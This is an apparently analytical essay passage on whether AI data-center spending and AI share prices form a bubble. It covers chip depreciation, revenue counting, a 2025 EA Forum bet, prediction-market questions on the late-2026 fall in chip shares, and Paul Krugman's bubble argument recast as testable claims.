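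*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates Burry's question from the one about overinvestment. Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, points out that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment. A company can also make a good investment and depreciate it badly. In the example where the cash a server brings in falls by a quarter each year, the owner earns exactly the required 10%, but straight-line depreciation gives a first-year profit of $22 billion on $100 billion of servers, when a 10% return would be $10 billion. Burry could be right about those early profits even if the data centers pay off.

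### What would prove Burry wrong

Depreciation over a server's whole life adds up to its price, so assuming too long a life only moves profit from later years into earlier ones. If Burry is right, the companies will eventually have to correct this, either by shortening the assumed lives or by writing down the servers, which means recording the lost value all at once. His claim can therefore be tested against the accounts for the years he named, and the 2028 accounts will be public by early 2029.

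Burry's total of $176 billion doesn't work as a threshold, though, because spending has outgrown it. If the four big spenders put 65% of this year's money into servers, as Alphabet does, they will buy about $475 billion worth. Depreciating those servers alone over six years instead of three will reduce recorded depreciation by about $200 billion by the end of 2028. If the servers really last four years, the gap is about $100 billion. So his total could be roughly right even if he is wrong about how fast chips wear out.

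A fairer test would be how long the chips remain useful. By the end of 2028, servers bought in 2024 will be four to five years old. If the companies still use most of them, and similar chips rent for more than their running costs plus a year's depreciation, the estimate of two- to three-year lives will look wrong. If several of the five companies have cut their assumed server lives to four years or less, or have written down tens of billions of dollars of servers, Burry will have been mostly right. Outsiders can't yet run this test properly because companies don't publish how many chips of each age they own, so Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from incomplete public information.

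A lack of write-downs would be only weak evidence that AI data centers will earn back their cost. Under the American rules that Rajgopal describes, a company must write equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the equipment's book value. If $100 billion of new servers will bring in $17 billion a year for six years, or $102 billion in total, no write-down is due. But at a 10% required return those servers are worth only $74 billion, a $26 billion loss that the accounts don't show. The test also usually covers groups of assets, so profitable equipment can hide losses on other equipment in the same group. The special items that Microsoft (2026) listed in July included write-downs in its Xbox games business but none for AI servers. Under these rules, that is little evidence that its servers will earn the required return.

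### Which revenue counts

Testing whether data centers pay off requires adding up the revenue they produce, which is hard to do from published figures because some money is counted twice. Anthropic recently spent on computing about $48 of every $100 its customers paid. The cloud company reports that $48 as its own revenue, so the two companies together report $148, although AI users paid only $100. The revenue Cahn calculates is needed corresponds to the $100, because his last step already includes a margin for the business that sells to the final customer. Adding cloud revenue to AI developers' revenue would therefore make the gap between needed and actual revenue look smaller than it is.

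Revenue is even weaker evidence of demand when the supplier owns part of its customer. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends all of it on that company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue before any user has paid anything. Microsoft holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The value of contracts its business customers had signed but not yet used rose 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Nearly 90% of its $214 billion of yearly cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading AI developers, so this problem affects its contracted future sales far more than its current sales. Nvidia also invests in AI companies that buy its chips, but says these investments are small compared with its revenue and that the startups raise most of their money elsewhere.

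Bundling AI with other products obscures AI revenue rather than inflating it. Microsoft sells its AI assistant, Copilot, both separately and in a package with security and office software, so it has to decide how much of the package price to count as AI revenue. Meta doesn't rent computing to outsiders, and it uses AI partly to choose which advertisements people see. The benefit appears as advertising revenue, and outsiders cannot separate it from the effects of a strong economy.

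Payback depends on revenue that wouldn't exist without the spending, and this figure doesn't appear in any accounts. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second, and Chittum reports that investors worry about AI replacing search. If AI answers replace searches that used to show advertisements, Google's AI revenue overstates what the company gained from the spending. But if people would otherwise have moved to a competitor's chatbot, the spending protected search revenue that nobody will credit to AI. A critic and a defender of the spending can read the same accounts and disagree about what would have happened without it, which is a smaller version of the joint-hypothesis problem.

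### Railways and fiber-optic cable

Defenders of the spending often compare it to building railways, which eventually attracted traffic. Cahn accepts the comparison but thinks it counts against investors, because many people lost money on railways and the benefit went largely to those who used them. He adds that the owner of the only track between two cities can charge high prices, whereas many companies rent out nearly identical GPUs by the hour and have to compete on price.

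In its report, JPMorgan named a repeat of the fiber-optic cable boom as its biggest fear. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more cable than customers needed at the time, and several of the largest, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet traffic later filled much of the cable, benefiting its new owners and people who watch video online.

A glut would be worse for owners of chips than for owners of cable. A cable left unused in 2001 was still good in 2008, but a GPU left idle for three years loses much of its value as newer ones come out. The buildings and power connections hold their value more like cable does, since a later owner can put new chips in them.

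Heavy use of AI therefore can't show whether the data centers were a good investment, and falling computing prices could even raise usage while ruining the owners. Lenders' losses are better evidence, and they are easy to date because a borrower defaults publicly on a particular day. JPMorgan expects debt to pay for $4.1 trillion of the AI buildout. But a default shows only that one project earned too little, and a successful project may have a careful owner with little debt.

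### Revenue claims with a date

Some company forecasts can be checked without any of these distinctions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company's cloud division, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two years of 40% growth would bring that to about $90 billion in the third quarter of 2028. Reaching $1 trillion a year would require annual growth of about 40% for five years, or 18% for ten. Jassy said "can", not "will", so falling short wouldn't quite make him wrong, but it would remove one of the main reasons he gave for the spending.

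Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse, its AI model, by more than 90% within a year, and says this will make Muse profitable once its revenue is large enough. The deadline for the cost cut is autumn 2027, though only Meta can measure the cost.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether the top two AI labs will exceed $1 trillion in combined revenue in 2030. If Anthropic meets its projection of about $195 billion for 2028 and a rival matches it, the two will have about $390 billion and will need to grow by about 60% a year for two more years to reach $1 trillion. This question avoids most of the counting problems because forecasters can add up what two companies report without deciding which of their customers' spending is new.

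Even if the two labs brought in that trillion in revenue, it wouldn't show that the data centers had paid off. If the labs spent 48% of it on computing, as Anthropic recently did, data center owners would receive about $480 billion and would still have to pay for electricity out of it. That is about half of the $940 billion a year needed to earn back $5 trillion of spending if servers last six years, so the owners would have to earn the other half from other customers.

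## A bet, two prediction markets and the November 2026 fall in AI shares

People who bet on a claim have to agree beforehand on what would settle it. Few of the forecasters in the earlier sections specified this. A bet and several online forecasting questions about an AI crash were due to end in 2026. AI shares fell steeply that autumn, so the conditions for settling the bet and the questions can now be compared with a real fall.

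### Remmelt's bet with Marcus Abramovitch

On 8 May 2025 two members of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, announced a bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt, who posts under his first name, would receive $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, if it did. If it didn't, Remmelt would pay $5,000. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

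- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000, so he would break even if his chance of winning were 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%. He put his chance at about 25%, so he expected to gain 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, so he expected to gain 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800. Both could expect a profit only because they disagreed, and their combined expected gain of $6,300 equals the $30,000 at stake multiplied by the 21-point difference between their probabilities.

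Eleven days later Remmelt lowered his estimate to about one in eight, at which the bet would lose him $1,250 on average, but he kept to it. He had also described the bet as a hedge, since he planned to give any winnings to someone who would organize communities against weakened AI companies, and that money would be most useful after a crash. At one in eight, the bet is still worth taking if a dollar is worth at least 1.4 times as much to him after a crash as without one. Outsiders can't infer Remmelt's probability from the stakes, for the reason Cochrane gave about share prices.

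The thresholds were very low. Nvidia's data center business was taking in about $36 billion a quarter when the bet began, so it had to shrink by 75% to meet its threshold. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion. Anthropic started 2025 with revenue of about $1 billion a year, and at that rate it had already taken in some $350 million by the day of the announcement. Within weeks, only Anthropic's 2026 revenue could still help Remmelt.

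He lost in January 2026. OpenAI entered the year with revenue of about $20 billion a year, so it passed $1.6 billion in roughly a month. Anthropic, at about $9 billion a year, passed $400 million in just over two weeks. Both had also easily cleared their 2025 thresholds. A shortfall at Nvidia alone would not have won him the bet, and Nvidia did not come close to one. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) gives Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 as $107.6 billion, more than twelve times the threshold.

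### What the loss says about Remmelt's thesis

Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 because AI companies were spending too much on data centers to run products that cheaper competitors could copy. He thought investment would probably collapse while subscription revenue mostly held up. A commenter immediately noticed that this didn't fit the bet, which he could win only if revenue collapsed.

Remmelt replied that the criteria were a compromise. He had proposed two measures of investment: AI's share of venture capital deals falling below 30%, and Anthropic's valuation falling below $30 billion. Abramovitch didn't want the result to depend on interest rates, tariffs, the wider market or one big funding round at an unrelated company such as SpaceX. Remmelt doubted that a valuation would show a slump in time, because a company can refuse to sell shares at a lower price. Revenue avoided these problems,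 but using it meant that the two men were no longer betting on what they disagreed about most.

Remmelt's loss is therefore only weak evidence against his thesis. He had a 75% chance of losing if his own 25% estimate of his chance of winning was right, and a 96% chance if Abramovitch's 4% was right, so the loss was only about 1.3 times as likely on Abramovitch's estimate as on Remmelt's. A win would have been much stronger evidence for the thesis, because it was more than six times as likely on Remmelt's estimate as on Abramovitch's.

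Remmelt's abandoned valuation measure would have been a better test. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so its valuation would have had to halve to meet his threshold. Anthropic went public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Remmelt would have lost that bet too, and the loss would have been evidence against an investment crash by the end of 2026. However, his own deadline was 2029, so his thesis is still open.

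### Six conditions on Polymarket

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of about 12%. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* opened on 19 November 2025. Its version for 31 December 2026 pays out if at least three of these six events occur:

1. Nvidia's share price closes 50% below its record.
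2. SOXX, an exchange-traded fund of chip companies, closes 40% below its record.
3. OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
4. Another company acquires OpenAI.
5. The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip is $1.00 an hour or lower for five consecutive days.
6. One of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista Networks or Super Micro Computer) closes 50% below its record.

One of these conditions was already met on the day the market opened. Super Micro, which builds servers, reached its record close of about $119 (split-adjusted) in March 2024. In mid-November 2025 its shares cost less than $40, about two thirds below the record. Part of the fall came after its auditor resigned in October 2024, which is weak evidence about demand for AI.

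Whether this counts depends on whether the sixth condition describes a state or an event. The rules require that the price "is down 50%" but also that the events "have occurred within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". A trader could reasonably think that Super Micro satisfied the condition on every day it closed below half its record, or that a supplier's price had to fall below that level after the market opened. The 90-day requirement is also unclear. It could mean that the three events must occur close together, or that they must occur close to the deadline, in which case nothing before October 2026 counts.

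If Super Micro counts, two more conditions had to be met for a payout, and the realistic candidates were those on Nvidia and the chip fund. OpenAI was unlikely to go bankrupt or be taken over within the year. GPU rental prices were nowhere near collapse in August 2026. An analysis published that month on the data site Dune reported that Goldman Sachs's indicators, which include those prices, were near the top of their range since 2022. So people trading on an "AI bubble" were mostly trading on whether Nvidia's share price would halve while other chip shares fell nearly as far.

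Some of the other conditions could be met without a bubble. A buyer might acquire OpenAI at a high price during a boom. The H100 dates from 2022, and its rental price should eventually fall as better chips replace it.

### Why the odds fell from 24% to 6%

On Polymarket, the odds of the AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 were about 24% in May and 12% in August. They were 6% on 10 October, four days after the S&P 500 first closed above 7,800, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

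The odds of any event with a deadline shrink as the deadline gets closer, so the fall in these odds doesn't show that traders had become much more confident in AI shares. If traders had thought the monthly risk was constant, odds of 24% in mid-May would have dropped to about 15% by mid-August and 9% by 10 October, even without any news. The actual odds were only a few points lower.

The price may also have reflected few opinions. It fell from 24% to 12% between May and August on about $106,000 of trading, which raised the market's total from $2.83 million to $2.93 million.

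24/7 Wall St. described Polymarket's 6% as a 94% chance that the AI trade would hold through December. This misreads the question, which covered a much rarer event than a fall in AI shares. Between 6 October and 20 November the main index of chip shares lost 36%, and the question could still resolve "no".

### Journalists as judges

*AI bubble pops in 2026?*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, resolves "yes" if either of two things happens during any three consecutive months of 2026. One is a sustained fall of at least 20% from peak valuations in the seven large technology companies. The other is a fall of at least 15% in the Nasdaq-100 that major financial media explicitly attribute to an "AI bubble burst" or something similar. The rules name Bloomberg, Reuters, CNBC and the *Wall Street Journal*. The odds were 25% in March 2026.

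The rules are meant to exclude crashes unrelated to AI. Under either condition, a crash caused by a war or a monetary shock doesn't count unless the media tie it to fears of an AI bubble. Journalists therefore decide the cause, with the same evidence as traders and a few hours to write. In March, one trader expected that a big technology sell-off would get the "AI bubble" label almost automatically, because so many people were already talking about one. If that is right, whether a crash counts depends on how popular the bubble story is as well as on why prices fell.

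The first condition doesn't specify how to combine the seven companies. If Nvidia falls by a third while Microsoft barely moves, the answer depends on whether the condition applies to their total value, their average or each of them.

Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* resolves "yes" if an exchange-traded fund that holds the seven companies falls by at least 35% within ten trading days, whatever the cause. The creator first set the threshold at 20%, but traders objected that a 20% fall would only return prices to their level of three months earlier. The creator raised it to 35% in October 2025, when one person had already bet. In the spring of 2026, the market's odds of such a fall by the end of the year were 20%.

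One trader objected to the ten-day window as well, arguing that a bubble's collapse is a large fall over months that lasts for years. The dot-com crash supports this objection. The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 27% in the two weeks to 14 April 2000, one of the worst stretches of that crash, and eventually lost more than three quarters of its value. A rule that required a 35% fall in ten days would probably have missed the crash. The trader suggested a fall of 40% from any peak, with no more than half of it recovered within a year. That is closer to what people mean by a burst bubble, but it would mean waiting a year for the answer.

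A question submitted to RAND in March 2025 had no rule about recovery, so a temporary fall in share prices could count as a burst bubble. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) defines a burst as a fall of 30% or more in shares such as Nvidia's. It adds that the burst might not be clear for 6 to 12 months but would be unmistakable afterwards. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 37% from their January peak by early April 2025, which met the condition within a month. By the autumn of 2026, they had risen to about two and a half times their April 2025 price.

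### The fall in October and November 2026

Chip shares peaked well before the rest of the market. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, reached its record on 22 June 2026 and lost about a fifth of its value in July. It had recovered much of that loss by 6 October, when the S&P 500 set its record. The closing levels in the table come from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), and from two EconoTimes reports, the one on Nvidia's revenue and *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

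| Date (2026) | Chip index | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | – |
| 6 October | 13,218 | 10% |
| 16 October | 11,137 | 24% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | 43% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | 35.5% |
| 3 December | 10,002 | 32% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | 36% |

At first, the fall was mostly limited to chip shares. The index fell on eight trading days in a row up to 16 October, while the S&P 500 lost less than 2% between 6 and 19 October. By 2 November the Nasdaq-100 was at least 10% below its peak for the third time that year. In MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, said people were questioning some of their assumptions about AI, mainly that all the money spent on it was well spent.

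On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, the Nasdaq-100 6.4% and the chip index more than 12%. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) reports fears that Democratic gains would slow the building of data centers, and *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds that investors expected more regulation and oversight from Congress. The chip index lost another 10.7% on 20 November. It jumped on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, but a new sell-off erased most of that gain the next day, according to *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026).

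That day the Nasdaq-100 closed at about 25,100, roughly 19% below its level around 10 October. AI shares then recovered for more than a week but fell again on 4 December, when the chip index lost 6.4%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links the December fall to a delay in Nvidia's quarterly filing and to concern over OpenAI's revenue. Ehsan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, almost 20% below its internal target.

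Interest rates were a possible cause of the fall throughout. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that the yield on ten-year American government bonds reached 5.08% on 2 December, and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week.

### How each question stood on 4 December

| Question | What counts as "yes" | Position on 4 December 2026 |
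|---|---|---|
| Remmelt and Abramovitch | two of three revenue figures below their thresholds | impossible since January |
| Polymarket | three of six events | open; Nvidia is the missing condition |
| Manifold, 2026 question | 20% fall in seven companies, or 15% in the Nasdaq-100 blamed on an AI bubble | open; the Nasdaq-100 fell far enough, but the cause is arguable |
| Manifold, ten-day question | 35% fall in seven companies within ten trading days | not met |
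| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 30% fall in shares such as Nvidia's before the midterms | met in April 2025 |

On Polymarket, the chip fund probably satisfied its condition on 20 November, when the PHLX index closed 43% below its record. The fund follows a slightly different index, but it lost slightly more than the PHLX index in October and November. Nvidia did not satisfy its condition. According to Stanciuc, its record market value was about $5.7 trillion, or roughly $235 a share, so it had to close near $117. It ended November at $152.55, about 35% below the record. If it had fallen to $117 before then, it would have had to rise 30% by the end of the month, but the whole chip index gained only 12% between 20 and 30 November.

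A "yes" therefore requires Nvidia to fall about another 23% from its end-November price within four weeks, and perhaps a ruling on Super Micro as well. Otherwise, Polymarket will record that the AI bubble did not burst in 2026, even though chip shares lost more than 40% of their value in five months of that year.

The Manifold question for 2026 could be resolved either way. The Nasdaq-100 fell more than 15% from October to November. Reports of the fall repeatedly mention AI but mostly attribute it to elections, regulation, Nvidia's management and a rethink of AI spending. A resolver therefore has to decide whether "AI worries" are similar to "AI bubble burst". The alternative condition, which concerns the seven companies, may not have been met, because on 5 November Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2% to 4%, much less than the Nasdaq-100.

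Whether this fall counts as a crash also depends on the choice between daily and monthly prices. The study of industry run-ups sets its crash threshold at a 40% fall and uses month-end prices. On daily prices, the index had fallen that far by 20 November, but at the end of the month it was down 35.5%.

### Does a crash confirm a bubble?

Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, thinks the fall may be the bubble bursting, based on a study by economists at Cambridge and London Business School. The economists used a language model to score about 468,000 articles on financial markets from 170 years of *The Economist*. Their method gives a high probability of a bubble when warnings are much more intense than usual. It gave 97% for September 2026 and 94% for the period before the dot-com crash.

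The method produced the 97% figure before most of the fall, which counts in its favor. But such a method has to be based on episodes that people already call bubbles, usually because a crash followed. It can show that journalists are writing as they did before earlier crashes, but not whether prices were above fundamental value.

A fall is still some evidence of overvaluation, because overvalued shares are more likely to fall than fairly priced ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chip shares had a 40% chance of such a fall if they were overvalued in June and a 20% chance if they weren't, since chip shares are volatile at any price. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of overvaluation at 67%, and someone who started at 10% should move to 18%. A person could be nearly certain after the fall only if they were nearly certain before it or believed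 that fairly priced chip shares almost never fall this far.

Bad news is the main reason AI shares might fall without having been overvalued. Suppose half of a chip company's value comes from future sales to American data centers, and an election convinces investors that those sales will be a quarter lower. The shares should lose 12.5%, about what the chip index lost on 5 November, even if the price before the election was exactly right.

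The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Voters backed limits on data centers on 3 November, yet the S&P 500 rose the next day and the Dow Jones index had its biggest gain on the day after a midterm election since 1982. If the results had lowered the value of AI companies, their share prices should have fallen on 4 November, when the results were public. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for data centers, but defenders of AI prices usually describe a market that reacts faster.

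Bond yields don't explain that day either. The ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November, which on its own should have made shares worth more. The yield was higher by early December, but the S&P 500 closed at 7,401 on 2 December, slightly above its level of 5 November. Much of the fall must therefore have come from lower expected profits, from investors demanding more compensation for the risk of owning AI shares, or from an end to overvaluation. We can't tell these apart from prices or, so far, from Nvidia's accounts. Its revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier in the latest quarter, and it expects about $130 billion in the next one, so if the fall reflected bad news about profits, that news concerned later years.

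Whether the fall supports a claim that chip shares were overvalued depends on when the claim was made. People who made it in June 2026 have been right so far, but those who made it at the end of 2025 have not, because even at its November low the index was 19% above its end-2025 level of 7,083. Nvidia, however, ended November about 18% below its price at the start of the year. The Polymarket question opened in November 2025, when people were already talking about a bubble, but if shares later set a new record, all of its share-price conditions measure the fall from that record. It could therefore resolve "yes" after a rise and fall that left buyers from 2025 with a profit.

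A recovery wouldn't prove the defenders right. The Nasdaq Composite rose by about 35% between late May and mid-July 2000, then lost nearly three quarters of its value by October 2002. Chip shares rebounded by 19% from 20 November to 3 December.

A better way to test the June 2026 price of chip shares is to compare the companies' later revenue with what investors expected at the time, as shown in analysts' forecasts. If chip companies meet those forecasts through 2028 but their shares are still well below the June level, lost sales can't explain the drop. Defenders of the June price would then have to argue that investors require a higher return than they did, or that prospects beyond 2028 have worsened. If the companies miss the forecasts because new laws stopped data centers from being built, the fall of 2026 will look more like a reasonable response to news.

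## One published bubble argument, claim by claim

Most arguments about AI shares are essays rather than bets or market questions, so a reader who wants to test one has to work out which of its claims could turn out false. One example is *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026), which the economist Paul Krugman published on 23 November, just after chip shares reached their lowest close of the autumn.

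Krugman argues mostly from figures for the whole economy. He doesn't forecast AI revenue, because he doubts he understands the technology or the markets well enough. He says he is "not quite as confident" as he was about the housing bubble in 2005, because AI is radically new and historical patterns may not hold, though he thinks they probably will.

Eleven days earlier, in the conversation *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), he had called himself "surprisingly uncertain". The economic figures barely changed in between, but AI shares fell further. That fall may be the main reason he grew more confident, but it is only moderate evidence of overvaluation.

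The table separates his four claims, and the verdict he draws from them, by what kind of claim each one is.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total share value is far above its usual ratio to GDP | measurement | revised data that put the September 2026 ratio near its average | Federal Reserve and GDP figures for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Productivity growth is only slightly above its 20-year average | measurement | growth well above 2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics release of 8 December 2026 |
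| Profits may rise at labor's expense | forecast | profits taking no larger share of national income in 2030 than in 2026 | national accounts for 2030, published in 2031 |
| Today's AI leaders will probably not capture those profits | forecast | very large operating profits at those companies | company accounts for 2031, published in 2032 |
| AI shares are in a bubble | judgment of value | no single observation | nothing, without a model of the right price |

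### Share prices and GDP

The ratio of the total value of American shares to GDP is called the Buffett indicator, after the investor Warren Buffett. Peck (2026), in *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning*, puts it at 238.4% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 209.3% at the end of 2021 and a low of 65.5% in early 2009. *Buffett Indicator Shows Stock Market is Strongly Overvalued*, from the commercial site Current Market Valuation, gives 244% for 30 June and reports that this is 81% above the historical average. Because the figures differ, a question about the ratio has to name its source. On either figure, Krugman is right that the ratio was unusually high.

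He likes the indicator because it needs no assumptions about future demand for AI or future earnings. That is true of the ratio, but not of the conclusion that a high ratio means high prices. Dividing the constant-growth formula for share values by GDP gives

$$\frac{V}{Y} = \frac{c}{r-g}$$

where $V$ is the value of all shares, $Y$ is GDP, $c$ is the cash that companies pay shareholders next year as a fraction of GDP, $r$ is the required return and $g$ is long-run growth. If $c$ is 6% and the gap between $r$ and $g$ is four points, the ratio should be 150%. It should be 240% if the gap is two and a half points, or if payouts rise to 9.6% of GDP. Anyone who calls 240% too high is assuming that none of these things has changed enough.

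Krugman considers whether faster growth and higher profits could justify high share prices. A lower required return could also justify them, but with ten-year government bonds yielding about 5%, investors would have to accept very little extra return for holding shares.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to overvaluation. American companies earn profits abroad that American GDP doesn't include. And if the total counts only listed companies, Anthropic's stock market listing in November added four or five points to the ratio without changing the price of any other share.

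The ratio has a mixed record as a warning. The S&P 500 fell by about a quarter after the 2021 peak, but someone who bought at the end of 2021 and held until 4 December 2026 gained about 9% a year before dividends. A critic can answer that shares are even more overvalued now than they were then, and the ratio alone can't show whether that is true.

### Productivity and the share of income going to workers

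Productivity is output per hour worked. When Krugman wrote, the latest figure was 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth averaged about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and, according to the Bureau, 2.2% a year since, which gives a 20-year average of about 1.7% or 1.8%. "Slightly above" was therefore a fair description.

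It was less fair two weeks later, after the Bureau revised its figures. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that estimated third-quarter growth rose from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, leaving productivity up 2.4% over the year. The revision nearly doubled the gap between current growth and the 20-year average. The choice of benchmark also matters, since Quartz (2026) gives an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, the same rate Krugman was looking at.

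Neither figure shows how much of the growth came from AI. Productivity grew by almost 3% a year between 1995 and 2005, and by much less in the following decade, even though software kept improving. Krugman also accepts that the big payoff may still come, so a low figure today can't prove his opponents wrong.

His claim about profits starts from the measured share of business output that workers received, which was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. He then forecasts that AI will lower this share further, "other things equal", because AI uses a lot of capital.

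But the 47% that doesn't go to workers includes interest, rent and depreciation as well as profit, and depreciation is high for AI chips. If AI moves two percentage points of output from wages to the cost of replacing chips, labor's share falls but shareholders gain nothing. A test should therefore use corporate profits after depreciation, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes, rather than the labor share.

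### Who will capture the profits?

Krugman grants, for the sake of argument, that AI will bring rapidly rising profits. He still doubts that today's AI leaders will receive them, because they face growing competition, including from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He writes that investors have valued these companies as future Microsofts when they may be future WorldComs.

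He credits much of this argument to the economist Dean Baker. Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, reports that the most expensive American models cost up to $40 per million tokens of output (a token is about three quarters of a word), while some Chinese models cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell models at 50 cents, but Baker calculates that earning $500 billion a year at that price would take 10¹⁸ tokens, or 75 trillion twenty-page papers. That is more than 9,000 papers a year for every person on Earth.

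The arithmetic is correct, but most tokens don't go toward writing papers. An AI agent working on a large program may reread its files at every step and use millions of tokens in an afternoon. Baker also writes that almost nobody has any use for the expensive models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, when its customers had cheap alternatives. His price ranges come from Google's Gemini chatbot, so they are worth checking against the companies' price lists.

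The argument is stronger as a claim about the future. In the conversation with Krugman, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, points out that nothing ties customers to one AI model. He says a customer who complains to Claude about high bills will get a suggestion to try ChatGPT and a file for moving their data there. Search engines and social networks were much harder for competitors to displace.

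Krugman applies the argument to both model developers and "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centers. Open-weight models threaten the developers far more. A business that switches from Claude to a free Chinese model still needs computers to run it, and may rent them from Amazon or Microsoft. His claim could be right about Anthropic and wrong about Microsoft, so a test has to name the companies.

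### From a growth forecast to a share price

Much of this argument seems to depend on AI's effect on the economy, and published forecasts of that effect vary widely. *Russell's Teapot*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports a survey in which 69 economists expected AI to add around 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2030. It adds that Alexander Arnon's 2025 estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model is similar, and that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate is less than half as large. At the high end, Goldman Sachs economists forecast in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year for a decade.

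The table assumes that each boost lasts ten years and that American GDP will be about $49 trillion in 2036 without the boost. The last column compares the extra output with the $156 billion of yearly profit that Anthropic needs by then to justify a value of $1.5 trillion under the simple assumptions of the earlier reverse valuation.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Extra GDP in 2036 | Anthropic's required profit as a share of it |
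|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points | under $0.5 trillion | more than 30% |
| Survey of economists, Penn Wharton | about 0.2 points | $1 trillion | 16% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | $7.8 trillion | 2% |

If Acemoglu is right, Anthropic's offer price looks very hard to justify. It could still be justified, because the company also earns money abroad and can take business from other companies without making the economy larger. If Goldman Sachs is right, the price still isn't necessarily fair, because 2% of the gain is a lot for one company when chip makers, cloud companies, competitors, workers and customers all want a share.

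Even the high forecast doesn't justify the value of the whole market. Krugman notes that share values would look more reasonable next to future GDP. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for ten years would make GDP about 16% larger and lower the ratio of share values to GDP from 238% to 205%, about the same as its 2021 record. Returning the ratio to the average that Current Market Valuation reports would take about six extra points a year for a decade. Justifying today's share values would therefore take a much bigger boom than Goldman Sachs forecast, a larger share of income going to profits, or a lower required return. But faster growth may raise the required return, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save.

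The low forecasts don't prove overinvestment either. INET compares $4.5 trillion of AI investment with the $2.9 trillion of extra output it derives from Arnon's estimate for 2025 to 2035, and concludes that the return will most likely be negative over the decade. But the gains would continue after 2035. If they grow steadily from zero, they reach about $0.5 trillion a year by then, and three more years would close the gap. However, companies would have to replace many worn-out chips in those years, and much of the extra output would go to workers rather than investors.

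### Two of Krugman's claims as resolvable questions

The first question covers the payoff that Krugman can't yet see in the productivity figures.

*Will output per hour in the American nonfarm business sector grow by an average of at least 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2031?*

- The source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised productivity release for the third quarter of 2031, due in December 2031.
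- The forecaster takes both index levels from that release, calculates the compound yearly growth rate and rounds it to one decimal place. Later revisions don't count.
- If the Bureau hasn't published the release by 31 March 2032, the question is void.

The threshold is halfway between the 20-year average plus Acemoglu's small boost and the same average plus Goldman Sachs's large one. A "yes" would fit the high forecasts much better than the low ones, but the years from 1995 to 2005 would also have met the threshold without generative AI.

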